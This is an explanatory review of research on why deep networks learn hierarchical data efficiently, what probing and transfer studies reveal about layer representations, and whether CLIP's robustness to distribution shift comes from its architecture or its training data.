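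To test whether the networks had learned to ignore synonyms, they swapped synonyms in the input and compared the resulting change in each layer's representation with the typical difference between two unrelated inputs. The two were about equally large with few training examples, but the change dropped close to zero once there were enough. In the task with 8 classes and three levels, the second layer onwards ignored swaps at the bottom level, the third layer onwards ignored swaps one level up, and so on. The layers all began to ignore these swaps at the same training set size, which was also where the test error fell.

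Two-layer networks did much worse. They needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs, even though they only had to reduce their error to 70% of the error from random guessing, instead of 10%. However, this experiment used only two levels of hierarchy and strings of four symbols, so the claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is an extrapolation from very short inputs.

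Two further experiments show that depth is not enough by itself. In the first, the researchers trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move and the layers learn no new features. These networks also needed exponentially many examples, even when their layout matched the tree. In the second, the researchers kept the same tree but chose the rules so that every pair was equally common under every label, which meant the counts gave no clue to the label. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two symbols and two rules, this version of the task is the parity problem, which is to decide whether an odd number of digits are 1.

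This agrees with Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture that depth helps mainly on tasks that a shallow network can get partly right. In the original Random Hierarchy Model, a single pair is enough to guess the label slightly better than chance. In the version without correlations, a single pair is not enough to beat chance, and the deep networks failed.

### Learning the hierarchy without labels

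Language models mostly learn from unlabelled text by predicting words. In the example with 8 classes, a network would learn nothing from predicting symbols, because all 16.8 million strings are equally likely. But if the rules leave some pairs unused, the symbols in a string carry information about one another.

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares three kinds of training on such data. In each case, the difficulty depends on the distance in the tree between the symbols being grouped and the network's prediction target. Each rule along that path that the network hasn't yet learned multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$. When the network predicts the label, the bottom level is the hardest to learn because it is furthest from the label. When it predicts masked symbols, the bottom level is easy, and each higher level needs $m$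 times as many examples as the one below, since the target is always at the bottom.

The third method avoids the long path by having the network predict its own representations. In data2vec, for example, a network receives a string with some symbols masked and learns to predict the representations that a second, slowly updated copy of itself computes from the complete string. Once the network has learned one level, that level becomes part of the target. The next level is then as close to its target as the first one was, so the number of examples needed does not grow with depth.

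| What the network predicts | Examples needed | With 4 levels | With 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | $n_c m^L$ | 65,536 | 4.2 million |
| Masked symbols | $v m^{L+1}$ | 524,288 | 33.6 million |
| Its own representations | $v m^3$ | 8,192 | 8,192 |

These figures are for $n_c = v = 16$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, and ignore constants and logarithms. The last row doesn't include learning the class labels, but the network needs only about $vm$ labelled examples for that once it has learned the rest of the tree.

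Korchinski and colleagues proved the last formula for a clustering algorithm, under conditions that typical random rules should satisfy. Their argument for data2vec relies on further assumptions, but experiments support it. On a four-level task, the number of examples data2vec needed grew roughly as $m^{2.8}$, close to the predicted $m^3$. For transformers of the same size trained to predict masked symbols, the number grew as $m^5$. So even with the same depth and the same hierarchy, the training objective can greatly change how many examples a network needs.

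### A proof for networks trained layer by layer

The counting argument applies to the first training step of a simplified network, and the experiments used only small grammars. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole task from about $m^L$ examples if gradient descent trains one layer at a time from the bottom up.

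Each layer of their network takes groups of $s$ neighbouring vectors, passes each group through a fixed set of random sine and cosine functions, and multiplies the result by a matrix of trainable weights. The layer is trained to predict the label from the first group alone, without using the layers above. One group is too little information to predict the label reliably, so the best the layer can do is output the probability of each label given that group. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same output, while groups with different parents get different outputs. The next layer uses these outputs in place of the true parent symbols. The bottom layer needs about $m^L$ examples, the next about $m^{L-1}$, and so on, so the bottom layer accounts for most of the total.

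The proof is an instance of a more general principle, which has three conditions:

- **The label must be correlated with the lower-level parts.** Otherwise the bottom layer has nothing to learn from before the layers above it have been trained.
- **The signal must be clean.** A layer trained to predict the label might start imitating work that belongs to the layers above, and later layers could not undo the resulting errors. This doesn't happen in the Random Hierarchy Model, because the exact symbols below a group give no more information about the label once the group itself is known.
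- **The features must be identifiable.** Predicting the label has to produce something the next layer can use, which here means similar outputs for synonyms and different outputs for everything else.

These conditions are sufficient for this kind of training to work, but Ren and colleagues do not claim that they are necessary.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows for large problems, and is of little use for small ones. Its full bound contains extra factors, including $v^2m^2sL$. In the example with 8 classes, multiplying this factor by $m^L$ already gives about 12.6 million examples, or three-quarters of all possible inputs, whereas the simple formula gives 4,096.

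The theorem also covers only half of what Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured. They also conjectured that a shallow network needs on the order of $m^{s^L}$ training examples, which would be $8^8$ in the same example. Nobody has proved this for the Random Hierarchy Model, so the evidence is still the small experiments and an informal argument.

### Two other tasks where depth reduces the number of examples

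For a different task, there is a proof that deep networks learn efficiently and shallow ones fail. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) study inputs made of $d$ numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$. With $d = 8$, the target is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8, \qquad x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8, \qquad x_1x_2\cdots x_8.$$

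The last product is the parity problem again, since it is $-1$ whenever an odd number of inputs are $-1$. The shorter products make it learnable. The first layer can detect the products of two numbers because they affect the output directly. The second layer multiplies these to find the products of four, and the third finds the product of all eight. The network therefore does not have to search all $2^d$ possible products, and the number of examples it needs grows only as a power of $d$. The number of layers grows as the logarithm of $d$.

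A network with a fixed number of layers can't approximate this function once $d$ is large enough, however it is trained, if its activation functions are smooth and its weights are not too big. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that such a network behaves almost like a low-degree polynomial. But at least a third of the target's average squared value comes from products of $\sqrt{d}$ or more numbers, which a low-degree polynomial can't match. The proof covers common smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, but not ReLU. The deep network in the theorem is also unusual, because its layers multiply features directly and training adjusts one weight at a time.

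*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the advantage of depth is smaller but still large in practice. The target function combines $d$ random inputs into $d^\varepsilon$ quadratic features, then combines those features quadratically to give a polynomial of degree four. Kernel methods, which use fixed features, need about $d^4$ examples. A method that first recovers the intermediate features should need only about $d^{2+\varepsilon}$. With 100 inputs and ten intermediate features, that is about 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

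They find the features from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the inputs and labels, not by gradient descent. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at around the predicted number of examples. The prediction still depends on an unproved conjecture about recovering the first set of features.

### Very deep hierarchies need labels at every level

In the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the input length. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proved that residual networks can learn much deeper hierarchies, in which the number of levels grows as a power of the input size, but the training data must contain much more information.

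Each training example comes with all of its labels. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, meaning that each depends only on whether some low-degree polynomial is positive or negative. Every other label is an easy function of simpler labels. For instance, curves and dark areas might help identify a wheel, and wheels and windows might help identify a car. Nobody tells the network which labels are simple. It trains one layer at a time and gets the simple labels right first. Residual connections carry these answers forward, so later layers can use them to predict harder labels.

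With only the label "car", the same task could be intractable, because a long chain of simple steps can compute a cryptographic function. The same obstacle limits the argument from compositional sparsity. Labels at every level split the task into a series of easy problems.

Daniely suggests that people provide many such intermediate labels, and that the internet contains a huge collection of them, from very simple to very complex. This might help explain the success of large language models, but the theorem doesn't test this explanation. Daniely acknowledges that a training example usually comes with only one of its labels, such as "dog" without "animal".

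The theorem also requires far more layers than is practical. With 10,000 examples, it needs more than 360 layers for each level of the hierarchy, even in the most favourable case. Most of these layers make already correct answers more decisive, so that the next level can rely on them.

### From artificial grammars to images and language

The proofs about the Random Hierarchy Model, the products of signs and the label hierarchies all assume that the layers are trained in sequence, whereas developers usually train them together. Cagnetta and colleagues trained them together and found that the networks needed the predicted number of examples, so this is mostly a gap in the theory. A bigger concern is that Ren and colleagues assume the designer knows $s$ and lines up the network's windows with the groups in the tree. The fully connected networks in the earlier experiments learned without this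 structure built in, but nobody has extended the proof to a tree whose shape is unknown.

Real data are also messier than these grammars. Korchinski and colleagues list the main simplifications: every tree has the same shape, each group of symbols has only one possible parent, and no rule is recursive. None of these holds for English, where sentences vary in structure, a phrase such as "old men and women" has two readings, and a clause can contain another clause.

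Attempts to compare the theory with real data have so far been indirect. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many examples CIFAR-10 should require from its 10 classes, assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol. The formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable and did not measure them. With five levels, the same formula would give about 31,000 to 7.6 million. The theory is therefore compatible with CIFAR-10, but this is a weak test of it.

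A more informative test is to add noise to a photograph and have a diffusion model remove it. With a little noise, only the details change. If images have a hierarchy like the one in these grammars, the top level, such as the kind of animal shown, should change abruptly once the noise passes some threshold, even though some smaller features of the original survive. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) derived such a sharp transition from hierarchical grammars and reports confirming it in images and text. This supports the idea that natural data have several levels of structure, but it doesn't show how many levels or synonyms they have, or that image classifiers learn by grouping synonyms.

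Korchinski and colleagues cite recent work linking how quickly language models improve with more text to how quickly correlations between words weaken with distance. This fits a theory in which correlations determine how many examples a model needs, although correlations can weaken in the same way in data without a tree structure. They also propose comparing data2vec with next-word prediction on increasing amounts of data. A large advantage for data2vec on small data sets would be much stronger evidence for their account.

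The question is hard to answer partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure how compositional a data set is. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition based on compression. Suppose the same block of code appears once in each of two programs. Turning it into a reusable function saves nothing in either program alone, but it shortens the two together. Their measure is the amount of information needed to describe the best model of the whole, given the best models of its parts. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed exactly in general, so they used approximations of the measure to generate strings and images with recognisable nested patterns.

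In the experiments and theorems on the Random Hierarchy Model, the training and test data come from the same distribution, although almost every test string is new. A training set of 4,096 strings contains 0.02% of the possible inputs, but it contains each of the 64 pairs about 64 times in every position. A network that ignores the choice of synonym should also work if some synonyms become much more common at test time. But if a pair never appears in training, the data provide no evidence about which other pairs it belongs with.

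## What do the layers of a trained network represent, and which of them transfer?

In networks trained on data from the Random Hierarchy Model, each successive layer was insensitive to one more level of synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues could check this because they had written the rules that generated the data. Nobody has a list of the hidden symbols behind photographs or English sentences, so for ordinary networks researchers usually test how useful a layer's representation is for other tasks.

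### Freezing some layers and retraining the rest

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into two groups of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained these on B. If the combined network is as accurate as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers are general enough for both tasks.

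Whatever A is, accuracy can also drop because neighbouring layers learn together, and the new upper layers may not find weights that work with the frozen lower ones. To measure this, Yosinski and colleagues repeated the procedure with network B's own layers, freezing some and retraining the rest on B.

The first two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly. The first layer mostly detects edges and patches of colour, as it does in nearly every network trained on photographs. Accuracy fell slightly with three frozen layers and more with four to seven. With three to five frozen layers, most of the loss came from separating layers that had adapted to each other during training, while with six or seven, most of it came from features that were too specific to A. Transfer was worse when A contained only man-made objects and B only natural ones.

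When the copied layers could keep learning on B, the network was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained on B alone. Longer training doesn't explain this gain, because networks that started from layers already trained on B, and trained for just as long, did not show the same improvement. The later layers were therefore a better starting point than random weights, even though they were too specific to use unchanged.

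In these experiments, the upper layers are trained on labelled examples of the new task, so the experiments show what can be learned from a layer's representation, but not whether the original network would be right about an unfamiliar input.

### Middle layers often serve new tasks better than the last

A linear probe is a version of the same test that takes less computation, since it replaces all the upper layers with one linear classifier. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced probes, found that accuracy rises with depth in convolutional networks tested on the task they were trained on. The pattern is often different on new tasks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a comparison on 32 text tasks in which the middle layers of language models consistently beat the last one, sometimes by up to 16%.

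Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, attribute this to distribution shift. They probed every layer of a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k on 11 other image data sets. The last layers did worse on data sets that seemed further from the pre-training photographs, such as images with added noise. After they fine-tuned the whole network on each data set, the last layer became the best one. The architecture and depth had not changed, so the earlier drop came from what the last layers had learned. However, they had no direct measure of shift and ranked the data sets by accuracy after fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether a low-ranked data set was unfamiliar or just difficult.

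A larger study avoids this problem by controlling the shift. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on corrupted copies, which were truly out of distribution for the probes. As the corruption got worse, probing worked best at earlier layers.

The same study trained more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision models and nine language models, and compared each location with the usual one, the last layer's output. The best location beat it by up to 10 percentage points in vision and 4 in language. For one version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the gain was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings. These gains are upper limits because the researchers chose the best location after seeing the test results.

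Depth explains only part of these gains. A transformer layer contains several steps, and the researchers probed the output of each one. Varying the depth but using only each layer's final output recovered 32% of the possible gain in vision and 39% in language. In vision, the best location was most often inside the last layer, at the wide middle step of its MLP, which gives a probe more values to use. In language models, it was usually the rescaled input to the MLP, between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on 24 text classification tasks.

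| Model | Last layer's output | Layer output at 60% depth | Rescaled MLP input at 60% depth | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Rescaling a vector adds no information to it, so part of the advantage probably comes from how easily a linear classifier can use the representation, not how much information it contains. The best depth also varies between models. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports that six of seven video and multimodal models had a middle layer that beat the last layer on at least one task, but no depth was best for all of them.

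The last layers of a language model specialise in finalising the prediction of the next token. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a trained linear map to turn each layer's representation into a prediction of the next token. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the network moved the permitted answers to the top of the ranking, and the second half chose between them.

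Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from a question about sentiment into the network while it processed a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied activations in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in the later layers. This fits the idea that middle layers contain more general information about a text and the last layers more about a particular answer, although they did not test transfer to new tasks.

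### The tunnel effect and neural collapse

Wojciech Masarczyk and colleagues described a similar division in image classifiers in 2023. In a network with more layers than its task needs, probe accuracy on the training task rises through the early layers until it nearly matches the accuracy of the whole network, then stays flat through the remaining layers, which they called the tunnel. These layers hardly affect in-distribution accuracy, but they compress the representation into fewer dimensions, which keeps the differences between the training classes and loses other differences. Probes for a different set of classes therefore become less accurate deeper in the tunnel.

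For example, a network that learns to tell cats from dogs may represent ear shape, fur length and size in its early layers, because each helps a little. Once the two classes are easy to separate, the remaining layers can move every dog towards the same vector without hurting performance on the training task. Those layers then contain much less information that a probe could use to identify a dog's breed.

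The limiting case is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. They continued to train classifiers long after the networks had fitted all their training images. In the last layer before the output, the representations of each class shrank towards their average $\mu_c$, and these averages spread out evenly. With $C$ equally common classes and an overall average $\bar\mu$, the angle between any two classes approaches the value given by

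$$\cos\left(\mu_c - \bar\mu,\; \mu_{c'} - \bar\mu\right) = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Under complete collapse, a network trained on ten classes maps its training images to ten evenly spaced points in nine dimensions. A probe that receives only these ten vectors can give only ten different answers, so on a new task with 100 equally common classes it would be right at most 10% of the time. Real networks lose less information because they only approach complete collapse, and do so on the training images. Unfamiliar images can fall between the ten points, which preserves some information about them.

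The tunnel effect would explain why the last layers of the vision transformer did worse under distribution shift and why fine-tuning fixed them. It also means that extra layers can harm transfer without lowering ordinary test accuracy.

How much information a network discards should depend on its training task, since a network that has to distinguish many kinds of image has to keep more. The larger probing study is consistent with this. Probing the best location instead of the last layer removed 15.7% of the errors in the original vision transformers, but only 7.6% in DINOv3, the model family with the most pre-training data. These families also differ in design and training objective, so the comparison is only suggestive.

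### Do separately trained networks converge?

If layers represent the structure of the world rather than the quirks of one network, networks trained separately should have similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that these representations become more similar as models improve, even when one model learns from images and the other from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

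Comparing two networks unit by unit makes little sense, because their units have different roles and often differ in number. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair $i$, let $\mathcal{N}^a_k(i)$ be the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in the vision model's representation, and $\mathcal{N}^b_k(i)$ the $k$ captions closest to caption $i$ in the language model's. The score is the average overlap:

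$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}^a_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^b_k(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 10$, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA score 0.135, which means they share an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours. Two unrelated representations would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

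Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between examples at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that it gives large networks inflated scores. Even for unrelated representations, the CKA score rises with their width relative to the number of examples. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which raises their best match by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling the examples so that images and captions no longer matched, then corrected the scores. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Better models are therefore more likely to place the same examples close together, but there is little evidence that their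 overall layouts converge.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that a collection of 1,024 pictures may contain few that resemble a given car, so two models can pick the same neighbours for lack of alternatives. When they raised the number of candidates to 15 million, the agreement score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection does not by itself destroy agreement. When the nearest 1% of the collection counted as neighbours, the agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. This is strong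 evidence that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the trend towards closer agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) traces this partly to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, 21 language models' agreement with a vision model had a correlation of 0.66 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But this comparison also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the objection about scale still applies.

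Even if different networks converge on the same representation, it may not be the right one. The three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues trained on coloured shapes all learned the same shortcut.

### Same output, different parts

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise the separate concern that a network can give perfect outputs and still have a poor representation. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that ordinary training tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces and entangle things that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and reuses it.

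The function $|x|$, an example that Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, also use, shows why this could matter. A network can compute it in either of these ways:

$$k\,[\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)] \qquad\text{or}\qquad a\,\text{ReLU}(x) + b\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

With $k = a = b = 1$, the outputs are identical for every $x$. Now suppose the slope doubles, but the new training data contain only positive inputs. Doubling $k$ corrects both sides at once. In the second version, the data lead training to double $a$ but provide no information about $b$, so the network stays wrong for negative inputs. (If the slope had really changed only on the right, the shared $k$ would cause the error.)

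The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. The complete picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and researchers can draw the activations of any hidden unit in the same way. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred such networks by choosing pictures they liked from sets of 15, and the software varied their choices to make the next set. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

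Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one, then trained a copy by gradient descent, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the hidden units are very different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth, whereas in the trained network it distorts the whole picture.

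The result also held for ReLU networks. Changing many weights at once in random directions gave the same contrast, so the contrast probably didn't arise because Kumar and colleagues examined the wrong units.

This shows that identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations, but it is weak evidence about training in general. Kumar and colleagues analysed in depth only three of the thousands of pictures that visitors had bred. Each trained network also had to draw only one picture, so reusing parts had little benefit. They acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) varied the depth and connections of networks that draw the same pictures, and found that the network's shape matters too.

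Two follow-up studies tested whether such representations have practical benefits. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on one part of their input range. Networks with unified representations, either built by hand or taken from Picbreeder, preserved the rest of the function much better, as long as the new data was consistent with the function's structure. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small transformer for having activations that a second network could compress. The transformer learned to solve unseen modular division problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Neither study tested a large language model.

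For large models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from inconsistent behaviour and other researchers' work. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Other researchers found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules about particular squares instead of the general rules of the game.

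These examples are suggestive, but a few failures could have many explanations, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can be fractured inside even when its answers are right. That is true of the skull, but it also means that correct answers can't be evidence against the hypothesis. Settling the question would require studying the internal computations of large models.

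According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers represent independent factors in the data in perpendicular sets of dimensions. Tracking the probabilities of five independent factors with three states each takes 10 numbers this way, whereas a table of all their combinations takes 242. The transformers learned the compact form even when they had room for the full table. When the factors were not independent, the transformers still started with the compact form and added dimensions later.

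This conflicts with the claim that gradient descent generally produces entangled representations. The representations could still be fractured, because a network can store two factors separately but use different weights to process the same factor in different contexts.

### What "abstract" can mean

Calling deeper layers more abstract can mean that they discard detail, that a linear probe can recover concepts from them, or that new tasks can reuse them. These properties can conflict. A fully collapsed layer discards all detail within a class and lets a linear probe recover the training classes perfectly, but the layer is nearly useless for any other task. Raw pixels contain all the information a new task could need, but a linear classifier can hardly use it in that form.

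Which property of a representation matters depends on what changes. If the test images are blurred but the labels stay the same, the network needs a representation that blur hardly affects. If the labels change, ignoring detail can hurt. For example, a layer that ignores colour helps the network recognise cars in unfamiliar colours, but makes it impossible to sort them by colour. If the network continues to learn, what matters is whether a correction made in one context carries over to others. A linear probe can't test this because it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

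## Does robustness to new kinds of images come from the architecture or from the data?

People who have learned what dogs look like from photographs can usually recognise one in a pencil sketch. Researchers test whether networks can do the same by training them on ImageNet, which contains very few drawings, and then showing them other kinds of pictures of the same objects.

ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures. ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles.

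Even the mildest of these changes lowers accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, although people do equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. In-distribution accuracy closely predicted out-of-distribution accuracy, and the relationship was the same for different architectures, training set sizes and training times.

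The relationship is close to a straight line when both accuracies are converted to log odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a model with in-distribution accuracy $x$, the line predicts an OOD accuracy $\beta(x)$ given by

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b,$$

where researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to a set of ordinary models. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed measuring how far a model rises above this line in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They called the difference effective robustness:

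$$\rho = \text{OOD accuracy} - \beta(\text{in-distribution accuracy}).$$

As an invented example, suppose $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 3$, so that going from photographs to sketches divides the odds of a right answer by three. If a network gets 75% of photographs right (odds of 3 to 1), the line predicts even odds on sketches, or 50%. If it gets 65% of sketches right, its effective robustness is 15 percentage points. A second network gets 90% of photographs right (odds of 9 to 1) and 75% of sketches (odds of 3 to 1), as the line predicts. Its effective robustness is therefore zero, even though it recognises more sketches than the first network.

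Like the second network, a better architecture usually makes fewer mistakes on both photographs and sketches, but the gap in accuracy between the two is still about what the line predicts. Taori and colleagues found that most robustness techniques did not lift models above the line either. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. But some models trained on extra data stayed on the line, so the amount of data could not fully explain the exceptions.

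The linear trend also fails in some cases. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a data set of tissue images. Sometimes OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. This could happen if the models differ mainly in how much they rely on a shortcut, because the model that relies on it most would do best in-distribution and worst when the shortcut stops working.

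### What made CLIP different

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures from the web (400 million in the original version). Training with a contrastive loss moves each picture's representation closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest.

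CLIP models scored far above the line. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports a CLIP model that scored 63% on ImageNet and 42% on ImageNet-Sketch. The line predicts only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for an ordinary ImageNet model with a higher ImageNet score of 68%.

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues set out to test which of them made it more robust. Earlier studies had ruled out the size of the training set, because training on random subsets of the same data lowered accuracy but left models on the same line. OpenAI had also found that the effective robustness of its CLIP models did not depend on their architecture or size.

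To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs and their class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two were about equally accurate on new kinds of images, and far less accurate than OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Neither the choice of phrases used for classification nor contrastive training on ImageNet images alone explained CLIP's robustness.

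Fang and colleagues then turned to YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it do better on shifted test sets than is typical for models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The researchers trained a network on the images without captions, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class, with that class as the label. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. The two had similar effective robustness, although the classifier used no language model. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution.

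*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) also found that robustness came from the data, by comparing networks with the same architecture but different training data. Encoders trained on web images were robust, while those trained only on ImageNet photographs were not. Many of the robust encoders, but none of the non-robust ones, also had a few outlier features, which are units whose activations are typically several orders of magnitude above their layer's average. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed these outliers but only part of the robustness, so robustness doesn't depend entirely on them.

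None of this shows which property of web data matters. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to diversity, but Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, found that the effect also depends on the test. They trained CLIP models on six collections of web images. Images from the stock photography site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Mixing two collections gave intermediate effective robustness, even when the mixture was twice as large as either part. If variety were enough, the mixture should have done at least as well as the better collection. It seems to matter more whether the training data contain images like those in the test.

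### How many sketches had CLIP already seen?

A web collection may contain the test images themselves or very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data, compared with 35% of those with no similar image there.

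Researchers tested whether CLIP's results came from training images that resembled the test images by removing those images and retraining. They started with ImageNet and about 200 million LAION images. For each test sketch, they removed every image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet training image was, 8.3 million images in all. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R reduced accuracy on renditions from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close matches therefore helped, but CLIP's accuracy on sketches was still about 30 points above the 14% predicted by the trend line for ImageNet-trained models.

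But this procedure removed only the sketches closest to the test images. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals could remain in the training data. The follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), showed that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier filtering, more than 11 million, were renditions.

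For the new study, they labelled thousands of images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest of the LAION images. They accepted only confident decisions, which gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. They then trained the same CLIP architecture on different sets of 57 million images and measured its average accuracy on several test sets of each kind:

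| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

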